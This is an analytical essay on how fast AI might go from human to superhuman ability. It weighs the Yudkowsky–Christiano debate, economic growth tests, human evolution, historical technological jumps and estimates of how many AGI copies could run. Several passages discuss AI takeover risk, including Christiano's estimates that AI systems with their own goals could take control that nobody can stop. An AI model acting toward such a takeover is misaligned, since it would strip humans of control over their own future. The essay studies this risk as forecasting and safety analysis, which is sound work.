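Yudkowsky doubted that AGI would come from a crowded field. Companies might spend a trillion dollars on AI in general while hardly anybody worked on the approach that led to AGI. Somebody could then spend a billion dollars on that approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million. He pointed out that the world was already spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no comparable team was trying to build the same thing.

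He thought Christiano's argument assumed a world in which investors notice every good opportunity in time. In such a world, he said, mRNA vaccine factories would have been ready when Covid-19 appeared, because somebody would have worked out their value beforehand. In the real world, many important technologies began as odd prototypes at the edge of a large field.

Christiano answered that technologies do begin this way, but usually have little effect at that stage. An early aeroplane has to become much better before it matters, and as it improves, more people start working on it and aviation comes to look like an ordinary industry. He thought machine learning had already reached that point. Its best-known surprises had come when the field was small, and companies could increasingly match the gains from new methods by making their models somewhat larger. He considered even the transformer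 a significant improvement but not a huge jump beyond what larger models were already achieving.

He also named conditions under which he would be wrong. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the field had spent $100 billion in its whole history and then spent a trillion in a single year, because somebody could then leap ahead by outspending everyone before them. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started.

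The economic argument depends on a guess about where AGI will come from. If it comes from LLMs or something close to them, thousands of people are already looking for the next improvement, so it is hard to see how any company could skip the intermediate stages. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs a different kind of algorithm, the money going into LLMs doesn't prevent a jump, since hardly any of it pays for work on his alternative. Christiano would reply that the alternative should attract money as soon as it showed promise, but Byrnes expects it to impress nobody until it is nearly finished.

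### Can the economy hide what AI can do?

Yudkowsky had another reason to expect little growth beforehand. He thought laws and habits would keep people from using the intermediate systems. He argued that aeroplanes, medicine and houses are expensive mainly because of regulation, so a slightly cleverer way to design them changes little. A car that can drive itself in 99% of situations is "economically almost worthless" if the remaining 1% keeps it off the roads. Flawless machine translation wouldn't remove the laws that stop companies from hiring across borders. He thought slightly cleverer systems would affect the economy only in the few places where nobody could forbid their use.

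Christiano thought these were the wrong industries to watch, because everyone expected housing and hospitals to change slowly. He expected rapid growth to begin with factories, solar panels, robots, power lines, and equipment for mining and data centres. He thought some country would allow it even if others didn't. Cotra later added shipping and research on hardware and software, where customers and regulators see little of what a company does.

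Yudkowsky had the somewhat stronger argument in this part of the exchange, which concerned the growth test. He imagined a world in which making computer chips is 2.5% of output and then quadruples. World output rises by less than a tenth, far short of doubling, but the world has four times as many chips with which to build and run AI. Yudkowsky was happy to count that as part of a takeoff. So AI could improve step by step, with each system nearly as good as the next, while the figures Christiano proposed to watch stayed close to normal.

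Yudkowsky's argument about regulation weakens the claim that the world will already look transformed before AGI arrives, at least in its economic statistics, but not the claim that nearly as capable systems will come first. Someone who expects gradual progress in ability and slow adoption could accept everything he said about regulation, but would have to stop treating economic growth as a warning sign.

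Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's effects can depend on whether it crosses some threshold of ability, so two almost equally capable systems might have very different effects. He was thinking mainly of recursive self-improvement. Christiano agreed that an AI that could rapidly improve itself would be far more consequential than one that couldn't, but he expected AIs that improved themselves more slowly to exist years earlier and to have large effects of their own. They disagreed about the premise that a slightly worse AI would do nearly as much, and neither changed the other's mind.

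### What were they still disagreeing about?

Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on timing than they sounded. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from below human level to above it in two hours, but could also take a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely. Cotra suggested that much of their remaining disagreement was about how much the earlier systems would matter.

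Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on, and the obvious candidate was Codex, a model OpenAI had just released for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that it would soon earn something under $10 million a year and that its value would then roughly double each year. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have the right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast of smooth growth.

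Yudkowsky had been saying that AlphaGo and GPT-3, an early LLM, had caught people with Christiano's views off guard. This exasperated Christiano, who thought that anyone who wanted credit for such surprises should be able to name some in advance. Yudkowsky answered that his confident predictions were about what happens after AI becomes far more capable than people, and that he expected the path to that point to be messy. His position is coherent, but it means that ordinary progress in AI can provide little evidence against it before it is too late for that evidence to matter.

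The closest Christiano and Yudkowsky came to a shared test was whether AI would make the world economy grow by 10% in a single year. Christiano thought this was very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve in a world with so many restrictions, though it was consistent with his view, and he agreed that it would look like the start of what Christiano had predicted.

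Astral Codex Ten reported that Christiano saw a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, meaning one that fails the growth test. He put the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky described at 10% to 20%. A takeoff can fail the growth test and still have plenty of intermediate systems. For example, output might grow by only half over the four years before it first doubles in a single year.

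### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 with what he called his most important sentence, a warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with their own goals decide what happens on Earth, much as humans do now, and nobody can stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as possible, and hopes governments will reduce it by slowing development.

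In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a week later (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimates about a one in three chance of superintelligence within the coming year if nobody slows down. He puts the chance of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. He said AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen.

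This is still consistent with the gradual view, which is about what comes before the most powerful AI and sets no minimum on how long the process takes. If AI doubles in some measure of ability in a year, then in six months, then in three, and the time keeps halving, every doubling after the first fits within the second year, even though no system is more than twice as good as the last. Something like this may already have begun. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

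Christiano's reasons for alarm also fit a gradualist view. He told the Toronto audience that there was meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, because the previous three to six months had looked roughly as he would expect them to look shortly before something very bad happened. On the strongest version of the jump view, there might be no such warning signs. His fear of a takeover doesn't require a sudden jump either. He said in 2021 that the danger of AI with the wrong goals had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff, although a fast takeoff would make early preparation more valuable. People could lose control of AI over a series of models, each only a little more capable than the one before.

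Christiano's present dates are harder to reconcile with his growth test. Suppose superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled within the following year. For that takeoff to count as slow, output would already have to have doubled over the previous four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year. World output is growing far more slowly than that. If it grew 3% in each of the first three years, it would have to grow about 83% in the fourth. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked what Christiano would conclude if everything came to a head by 2025. Christiano said his prediction would have been wrong if that meant AI rebuilding the solar system, rather than just a world in which "things feel crazy".

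Christiano could still pass his own test if superintelligence took many years to change the economy. Output might then grow by 20% a year for four years before it first doubled in a single year. But much of the transformation would come after superintelligence, whereas his 2018 essay put it before. His comments in the interview with Patel also point towards that order, since he said that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still be more than humans could compete with or control.

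## What do human evolution and past inventions show about sudden jumps?

Christiano expects AGI to follow systems that are nearly as capable, because most technologies have had such predecessors. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is the human species, which went from stone tools to nuclear reactors with a brain much like a chimpanzee's. The two spent a good part of their 2021 debate on this case and took the rest of their examples from the history of invention.

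### How different are humans from chimpanzees?

Like Byrnes, Yudkowsky starts from the fact that brains which evolved for Stone Age life could also master metallurgy and nuclear physics. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to an ape must have produced all these abilities together. If evolution could produce such a change by chance, AI developers might too.

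The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees may not be as small as the familiar figure of about 1% suggests. That figure counts only single-letter changes in stretches of DNA that line up. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* reports that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome doesn't match another's in a simple one-to-one way. Part of that mismatch arises because repetitive DNA is hard to align, and differences there needn't affect the brain. The paper also dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to about six million years ago.

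Evidence about the brain itself supports Yudkowsky better. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times the 28 billion that *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* estimates for chimpanzees. The gap is only about twofold in the cortex, the part on which Byrnes bases his case for a missing learning method. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts the human cortex at about 16 billion neurons, and *The elephant brain in numbers* puts the chimpanzee's at 8 billion.

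The human brain follows the pattern of other primate brains. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, it has the mass one would expect for its number of neurons, and is remarkable mainly for how many it has. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution* calls it "more or less a scaled-up version" of another primate's brain, and attributes the growth to changes in how a few regulators switch genes on and off.

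Human and chimpanzee brains differ in more than size. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites figures that put the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning, at nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. Neuron counts also don't capture changes in wiring. Still, a doubling or tripling in size with some rearrangement is a modest change compared with the large difference in what the two species have done.

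### Evolution wasn't selecting for engineers

Christiano replies that evolution left easy improvements unmade because it wasn't selecting for them, an argument the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on inventing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge. Some simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at all of these without helping any one chimpanzee raise more young. Natural selection doesn't favor a change for benefits that would come many generations later, and it acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from what they teach their successors. Once circumstances changed and selection did favor these skills, they could improve very quickly.

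AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make useful systems all along. If a simple change would make a system far more useful, they have a strong incentive to make it as soon as they can. According to AI Impacts, this reply implies that selecting for human-like success from the start should at some point have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a human but somewhat worse. Christiano expects AI to pass through a similar intermediate stage.

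Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, it gives a reason why AI might develop differently from hominids but doesn't derive the shape of the new curve, and Christiano just goes back to assuming a smooth one. Yudkowsky conceded that generality should grow at least somewhat differently when people aim for it, and that LLMs already covered wide areas shallowly. But he argued from the human case that very general designs exist, regardless of who is searching for them and why. He also claimed that evolution skipped the stage with 95% of the generality but only 10% of the impact because "that's not how the underlying cognitive technology worked".

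That last claim goes beyond the evidence. Evolution passed through intermediates, including *Homo erectus*, which Yudkowsky himself called "a slightly worse human". It survived for well over a million years, but because it went extinct, there seems to be nothing between chimpanzees and modern humans. Yudkowsky can fairly say that *Homo erectus* had far less than a tenth of the impact of modern humans, but the reason may be less its brain than how little knowledge it inherited.

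Ngo questions whether AI developers would find the kind of simple improvements that evolution may have missed. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made some animal much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful change to their AIs. Scientists sometimes overlook promising approaches. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple neural networks, most of the field dismissed neural networks altogether. Ngo also doubts that anyone watching chimpanzees who hadn't seen an example of cultural learning would have guessed how much it could help them.

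His other worry is that developers may want usefulness but train for something else. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text because that is easy to score, and people hoped that useful skills would follow. Evolution produced human science in much the same way, as a by-product. Christiano accepts that this mismatch can occur within a single training run, but not across the whole field, because somebody can always choose a better training target. One reply to Ngo, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, also emphasizes the choice of target. It argues that culture did little for an animal's immediate fitness but is plainly useful, so people who select for usefulness should find it even if they are no better at searching than evolution was.

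Christiano's reply is therefore a good reason not to assume that AI will follow the pattern of human evolution. It is less convincing for abilities that developers don't know they should want.

### Did culture do the work?

A rival explanation is that individual humans aren't so much cleverer than apes, and that accumulated knowledge accounts for most of the difference between them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, summarised it in a discussion that Christiano, Ngo and colleagues held after the debate. In his summary, human brains reached a threshold at which knowledge could build up from one generation to the next, and "it was culture that built those spaceships". The timing fits this explanation, since people with roughly modern brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a reactor. A person who grew up with nobody to learn from wouldn't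 build one either.

But culture may have a threshold too. Ngo cites work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland, which suggests that culture becomes much more valuable as copying gets more accurate. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average, counting the one that gets it wrong. At 50% accuracy it lasts two generations, at 60% two and a half, at 90% ten, and at 99% a hundred. So a species whose copying improved steadily would see little benefit for a long time and then a great deal.

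So the cultural explanation still allows for a sudden jump, because the stock of knowledge could take off suddenly even if brains improved by small steps. Ngo considers this one of the two most likely reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. The other is Christiano's explanation that evolution didn't select for it. Ngo sees a difficulty with that explanation, because many animals have evolved to help each other, starting with their relatives. If teaching would have been so useful to chimpanzees, it could have started in families too.

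Christiano guesses that humans took over when their culture began to improve things about as fast as evolution could improve their minds, over a few hundred thousand years. If human culture had improved things more slowly, a cleverer descendant would have taken over instead, and if it had done so faster, a less clever ancestor would have. He is less sure of this than of the same reasoning about AI, because natural selection wasn't directed at producing a species that would take over.

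It isn't clear that AI could repeat the cultural leap. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the leap had causes peculiar to evolution. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once people could pass on what they knew, humanity could improve thousands of times faster than through genetic change. AI developers already avoid this loss, since they can train each model on the written record and on what earlier models produced. Pope expects AI to speed up its own progress through similar channels, but by a smaller relative jump. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that, on Pope's account, humans made their leap through those same channels.

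*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly agrees with Pope. It grants that language and science might not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. But it adds that the human leap might have required several abilities to all be good enough, and that AI might still lack one that apes already had, such as long-term memory. It argues that nobody understands what changed in humans well enough to know how close today's AI is to the same point.

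It also suggests that a model three or four times larger might be enough, since a human brain is about that much larger than a chimpanzee's. Its own notes make this look less likely as a general rule. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion adjustable connections in 2019, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion four years later. That is more than six triplings, and none of them improved LLMs as much as a single tripling seems to have improved apes. A still larger model could cross a threshold. But as AI Impacts points out, adding hardware is such an obvious way to improve an AI that developers would probably have done it before reaching any given level of ability. A sudden gain would need some other discovery that made the extra hardware much more valuable.

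Human evolution shows that modest, gradual changes to a brain can eventually have enormous effects, but not that the final change was a single trick or that it was quick, except on an evolutionary timescale.

### How often has technology jumped?

Inventions offer many more cases than evolution does. The largest attempt to count them is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group looked for inventions that might have caused jumps, chose measures such as the height of the tallest building, and worked out how fast each measure had been rising. It then calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new record came.

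The researchers searched 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a hundred years. Many of these came from short or noisy data, where it was hard to say what the trend had been. The researchers judged only 14 of the 39 largest jumps to be clear breaks. They traced these 14, which were spread over 12 trends, to ten events.

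| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | First of five ever-taller pyramids |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Replaced ships |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Far faster than the first cable |
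| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted extreme range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Valuable crossing, new design theory |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, vast spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | The range itself required great speed |
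| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | New class of material |

Several of these jumps mattered less than their size suggests. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each one. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first telegraph cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after about a month. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

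These cases fit a wider pattern. Of the 39 large discontinuities, 32 were in features that are desirable but aren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Six of the trends measured more directly how well a product did its job, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker, and together they had two discontinuities, neither of them large. This supports Christiano's claim that progress tends to be smooth when people work to improve what they care about, although six trends is a small sample.

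The counts probably exaggerate how often technology jumps, because the researchers chose trends in which they expected jumps. Even so, a given trend had only about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear break, or about 1% per decade. Grace still concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. She also found that in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose about fourteen times as fast as before. If that pattern holds for AI, a sudden gain would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

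Only two of the trends were about AI. The best chess programs never jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet is the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. It was only a few years ahead of its trend, which covered just two years. Ngo doubts how much the other trends say about AI, since computing power grows exponentially whether or not anyone has a new idea. An idea that came later could be run on far more hardware and so produce a larger jump. He would rather compare AI with fields that depend directly on a resource that is quickly getting cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

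### Every measure starts from zero once

The AI Impacts study excludes jumps from zero, because every measure has exactly one and most are of no interest. For example, when the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one, a bigger increase than in all of previous history. Broader measures, such as the number of scooters of any kind, start from zero much less often, and people had ways of getting around long before there were scooters.

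AGI will certainly be a jump in one sense, because the number of AGIs will go from zero to one. It might also bring a new ability that is already at a high level when it first appears. The first aeroplane, for instance, had a wingspan of 40 feet, and nobody had to build one the size of an albatross first. AI Impacts replies that when a new ability matters, it usually also affects some older, broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. If AGI suddenly transformed the economy, that older measure would jump too, and such jumps are rare.

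This reply is strong against the view that AGI's effects must jump just because AGI is new. But a new technology can be so much better than the old ones that the broad measure jumps too, as the speed of transatlantic messages did in 1858.

### The first nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold is the pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. In December 1942 it became the first to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows until something stops it if k is above 1.

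The builders raised k gradually, by adding a little material at a time. But over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about a 22,000th of its size if k is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. The If Anyone Builds It supplement notes that nothing in the underlying mechanics changes when k passes 1, and no "superneutrons" appear. Yudkowsky adds that an almost critical pile existed about an hour earlier but was no use as a source of power.

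The pile's builders also had a great deal of warning. If a steady source adds 100 neutrons to each generation, the total settles at 100/(1 − k), which is 1,000 neutrons when k is 0.9, 10,000 when it is 0.99 and 100,000 when it is 0.999. Fermi's team measured this rise as they added layers and could predict when the pile would go critical. They could control it afterwards because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay of seconds or more, which slows the growth when k is only just above 1.

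Crossing the threshold did not change the world that day. The pile ran at about half a watt, and a reactor that could make plutonium in quantity took nearly two more years. A gradualist can therefore accept the threshold and still find the useful stages in between.

The pile does show that a smooth change in input can produce a sharp change in behaviour. But we would need evidence about AI research itself to know whether it has a similar threshold, at which AI's improvements to AI become self-sustaining. The analogy also leaves out that the pile was predictable because Fermi had a theory from which he knew what to measure. The supplement's main criticism of AI is that nobody has such a theory of intelligence.

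### The Wright Flyer

In 1903 the Wright brothers made the first controlled, powered flights in a heavier-than-air machine. They had already built gliders and tested wings in a wind tunnel. Yudkowsky points out that no earlier aeroplane flew in the same way but 80% slower. One would have been hard to build, because a wing needs a minimum speed to lift its load. Powered flight itself therefore arrived quite abruptly.

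The rest of the aeroplane's history was much smoother. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and airspeed records between 1903 and 1976 had just one jump of more than ten years' progress, a 19-year jump in 1956. That fits Christiano's view that early aeroplanes had to improve a great deal before they mattered. He thinks the Wrights knew some things that others didn't, but that one small discovery seldom has a large effect without a lot of further work.

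In 1919, aeroplanes did cause a large jump in the time it took to cross the Atlantic. Grace shows that it came from steady progress. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly that of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Gradual improvements in range and speed produced a jump of 351 years on a measure that depended on both, and anyone who followed the two trends could have predicted it.

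Something similar could happen with AI if nobody could use a system until it was complete, because the parts developers finished first would keep improving in the meantime. But unlike an aeroplane that can fly only halfway to Ireland, an AI that can do half of a job is often useful because, as Ngo notes, people can fill in what it lacks. So jumps of this kind are more likely where people can't step in, or where checking the AI's work takes as long as doing it.

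### AlphaGo and the transformer

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Only five months earlier, a previous version had beaten the European champion, a much weaker professional. AlphaGo's main parts all had precursors: neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions, and a search through possible continuations. Playing strength therefore jumped above its trend even though the methods had developed continuously.

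Christiano attributes the jump to the lack of earlier spending on Go, and expects that progress would look smoother if plotted against research spending instead of time. He admitted that he didn't know the history in detail. Chess gives his explanation some support. Developers had competed to build better chess programs for decades, and the largest notable lead was about four years, in 2008. But two games are weak evidence that progress is generally smoother in crowded fields than in neglected ones. The explanation would also have been little help in predicting the jump in 2015, because people outside DeepMind couldn't see how much the company was about to spend.

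The transformer was a small technical step that made a large difference to users. The If Anyone Builds It supplement grants that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was no great improvement over competing designs, but says that it still made AI qualitatively more useful. Yudkowsky saw the same thing in the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, when many abilities seemed to click at once. Yet about five years passed between the first transformer in 2017 and the chatbots that made it famous. Researchers and companies used many intermediate models during that time, so the technology's developers did not experience the jump that people who first used it in late 2022 did.

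Christiano suggested comparing such cases by asking whether people build the first working version of something before or after it would be "a really really big deal". He thought coding assistants came somewhat before that point. The Wright Flyer and the first transformer also arrived years before planes and transformers mattered much, which left time for weaker versions to spread.

### Is AGI more like a bomb?

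Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the gradual view, because the first version was devastating. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, by weight, to about twice its power. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump. The bomb used a newly discovered physical process, it needed a critical mass to work at all, and the United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on it. By the time scientists realised the bomb was possible, it was also already worth building on a huge scale. Cost, another important measure, may not have jumped, since AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

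In the discussion that followed the 2021 debate, Christiano and colleagues argued over whether history is any guide to AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, would start with how often past technologies had a sudden, large effect. If one in twenty did, he would give AI about a 5% chance of having one, then adjust for anything unusual about AI. He thought "entirely new physics" would have been a good reason to raise the estimate for the atomic bomb, but he saw nothing comparable in AI. He expected AGI to be more or less today's AI on a larger scale.

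Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the starting figure was nearly worthless. He said that somebody who walks into a bookshop shouldn't worry that most shops don't sell books. He argued that general intelligence has already taken over the world once, in humans, so the record of telescopes and steam engines has little bearing on what it can do. He thought people should estimate AGI's power from what is known about minds, just as they should estimate the power of a new kind of bomb from its physics.

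Ngo took a position between them. He agreed that facts about intelligence should count for more than facts about other machines, but said we can also learn from history about the people who invent things. It suggests that great leaps of insight are rare, so people will probably take a route to AGI that doesn't need one, if such a route exists. Bensinger answered that this doesn't show how large the explosion will be when they get there. Both can be right, since Ngo's point is about how people will find AGI and Bensinger's is about what it will be able to do. History is better evidence about how people will find it, and favours small steps if LLMs are already on a route to AGI. If they aren't, as Byrnes believes, the bomb is a closer precedent than the Flyer.

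## Would the first AGI start far above human level?

The first atomic bomb was devastating because it released a kind of energy no earlier weapon had used. Tyre thinks the first AGI could also be extremely powerful from the start, but mostly because of strengths today's AI already has.

LLMs already have more factual knowledge than any person, can process whole books at once, and read and write far faster than people. If they lack an ingredient of AGI, the first system to include it could have all these strengths from its first day, which is what Tyre means by "born superhuman". Such a system might be as crude an AGI as GPT-2 was an LLM, and still be the most capable being on Earth. It also wouldn't need time to orient itself, since it would start with extensive knowledge of the world.

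In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list other advantages that software has and brains lack, including perfect copying. Once an AI has learned a job, its owner can copy its program and memory to get a thousand equally experienced workers that afternoon. Copies can also pool what they learn, though the paper warns that an AI can't always tell from recordings of another system's experience which decisions caused which results. The researchers define AGI as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, but they expect even that system to be superhuman at many tasks, because today's models already are.

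### How many people would it equal?

Suppose a company can run 100,000 copies of the first AGI at once. Assume that each copy works as well as a competent person, thinks ten times as fast, and works all 168 hours of the week instead of 40. Then the copies do as much work as

100,000 × 10 × (168 ÷ 40) = 4.2 million people.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the total assumes that no copy ever waits and that the work divides neatly among the copies. If each copy spent half its time waiting for experiments to finish or people to reply, the total would fall to 2.1 million. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them checking a proof are less useful than a thousand different mathematicians.

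The number of copies is hard to estimate even for AI that already exists. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI's models produced each day. A person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which suggests 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which suggests only 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

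Forecasts for AGI itself are often higher. *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner quoted in *Counting AGIs*, suggests "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", soon running at more than ten times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at fifty times human thinking speed. Assuming the same working week as above, those copies would work as many hours as 210 million people, and each would be better at the work than a person.

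### Is reaching human level the hard part?

Byrnes also expects AGI to pass human level almost at once, but his argument relies on his analogy with AlphaZero and doesn't require AGI to inherit anything from LLMs. It took a lot of work to get a self-taught program to the level of a skilled player, but very little more to make it strongly superhuman. Because AlphaZero wasn't copying people, there was no reason for its progress to slow when it reached their level. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a system that can reach human understanding from scratch could go beyond it with more training and a trivial amount of extra research.

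He also lists ways to improve on the brain once somebody knows how it works:

- Give it more neurons.
- Run it faster.
- Make it curious about ideas and keen to get things done, instead of interested in status and gossip.
- Find whatever makes human geniuses exceptional, and add much more of it.
- Copy it, merge what the copies learn, and let them communicate far faster than people can talk.

Unlike Tyre's AGI, the one Byrnes describes might know little about some subjects at first. If nothing in its training covered cryptocurrency, it couldn't immediately answer a question about it. But Byrnes expects it to spend a day reading and experimenting, the equivalent of months or years of human thinking, and then understand the subject more deeply than any human expert. So even if he and Tyre are both wrong about what the first AGI inherits, it might still surpass everyone within a week.

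The AlphaZero analogy looks strong at first because of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in the same way. Between the 15th and 40th hours of a training run, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best, with less than a threefold increase in total computation. These figures come from the most detailed reply to Byrnes. Greenblatt wrote the reply, since the commenter links to *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) as his own post.

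Greenblatt thinks a single training run makes the improvement look too easy, partly because the final program used a larger network and trained for much longer. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers designed each program to suit the amount it had. He admits that even this increase is small in some ways. A company could buy 30 times as much computation fairly quickly, but 300 times as much might take years.

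Go was also unusually easy to practise. Another commenter points out that game-playing programs can generate unlimited data, get a clear result from every game, and lose nothing when they fail. An AI learning to run a drug company would have none of those advantages. The analogy is therefore best for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many attempts quickly, and weaker where results take months.

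### Are these advantages already in use?

Gradualists reply that AI's speed, knowledge and ability to be copied will be making up for its other weaknesses before AGI arrives. An AI that learns slowly can practise more, and one that makes careless mistakes can check its work fifty times. By the time such a system can do everything a person can, it will be using much of its advantage to match people.

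This would change the sum above. Suppose the first AGI does a competent person's work only because it thinks ten times as fast, and would do a tenth as much at human speed. Multiplying by ten for speed would then count the same advantage twice. Without that factor, the 100,000 copies do the work of 420,000 people, and their only remaining advantage is that they work a longer week.

Today's AI can be copied too. AI Impacts compares AGI to a new audio player, which can appear on millions of computers at once but changes little because each computer already had a slightly worse one. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers were already available in 2025, though only for tasks that AI could do, and OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on its fluid-flow problem. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based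 on leading models at once. If AGI arrives then, and the gradual view is right about how capable those agents are, it will replace an enormous workforce of slightly less capable AIs.

The number of AI copies can also grow quickly without any gain in ability. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI workers at a given level can grow about 25-fold each year, because companies' computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold and the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls to about a tenth. They expect similar growth before and after AI research effort matches that of humans. At that rate, 100,000 AI workers could become 2.5 million in a year.

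But people can't always use an AI's strengths before the rest of it is ready. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation, but AI Impacts concedes that a human driver can't benefit from a computer's fast reactions if the computer can't drive safely. Tyre's argument depends on there being many jobs where people can't use an AI's strengths until it can do the whole job.

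The effect can be large. Suppose a project would take a person 40 hours, and an AI works fifty times as fast as a person. The table shows how long the project takes if a person has to do whatever the AI can't.

| Share of the project the AI can do | AI's working time | Person's working time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 minutes | 4 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 95% | 46 minutes | 2 hours | 2.8 hours |
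| 99% | 48 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 100% | 48 minutes | None | 0.8 hours |

If the AI goes straight from automating 90% of the work to 100%, the project takes about a sixth as long. If it passes through the stages in between, each step cuts the time by about half or slightly less. So the gradualist reply is strong if people can automate the remaining work piece by piece, but weak if all of that work needs the same missing ability, such as learning on the job, and that ability arrives all at once.

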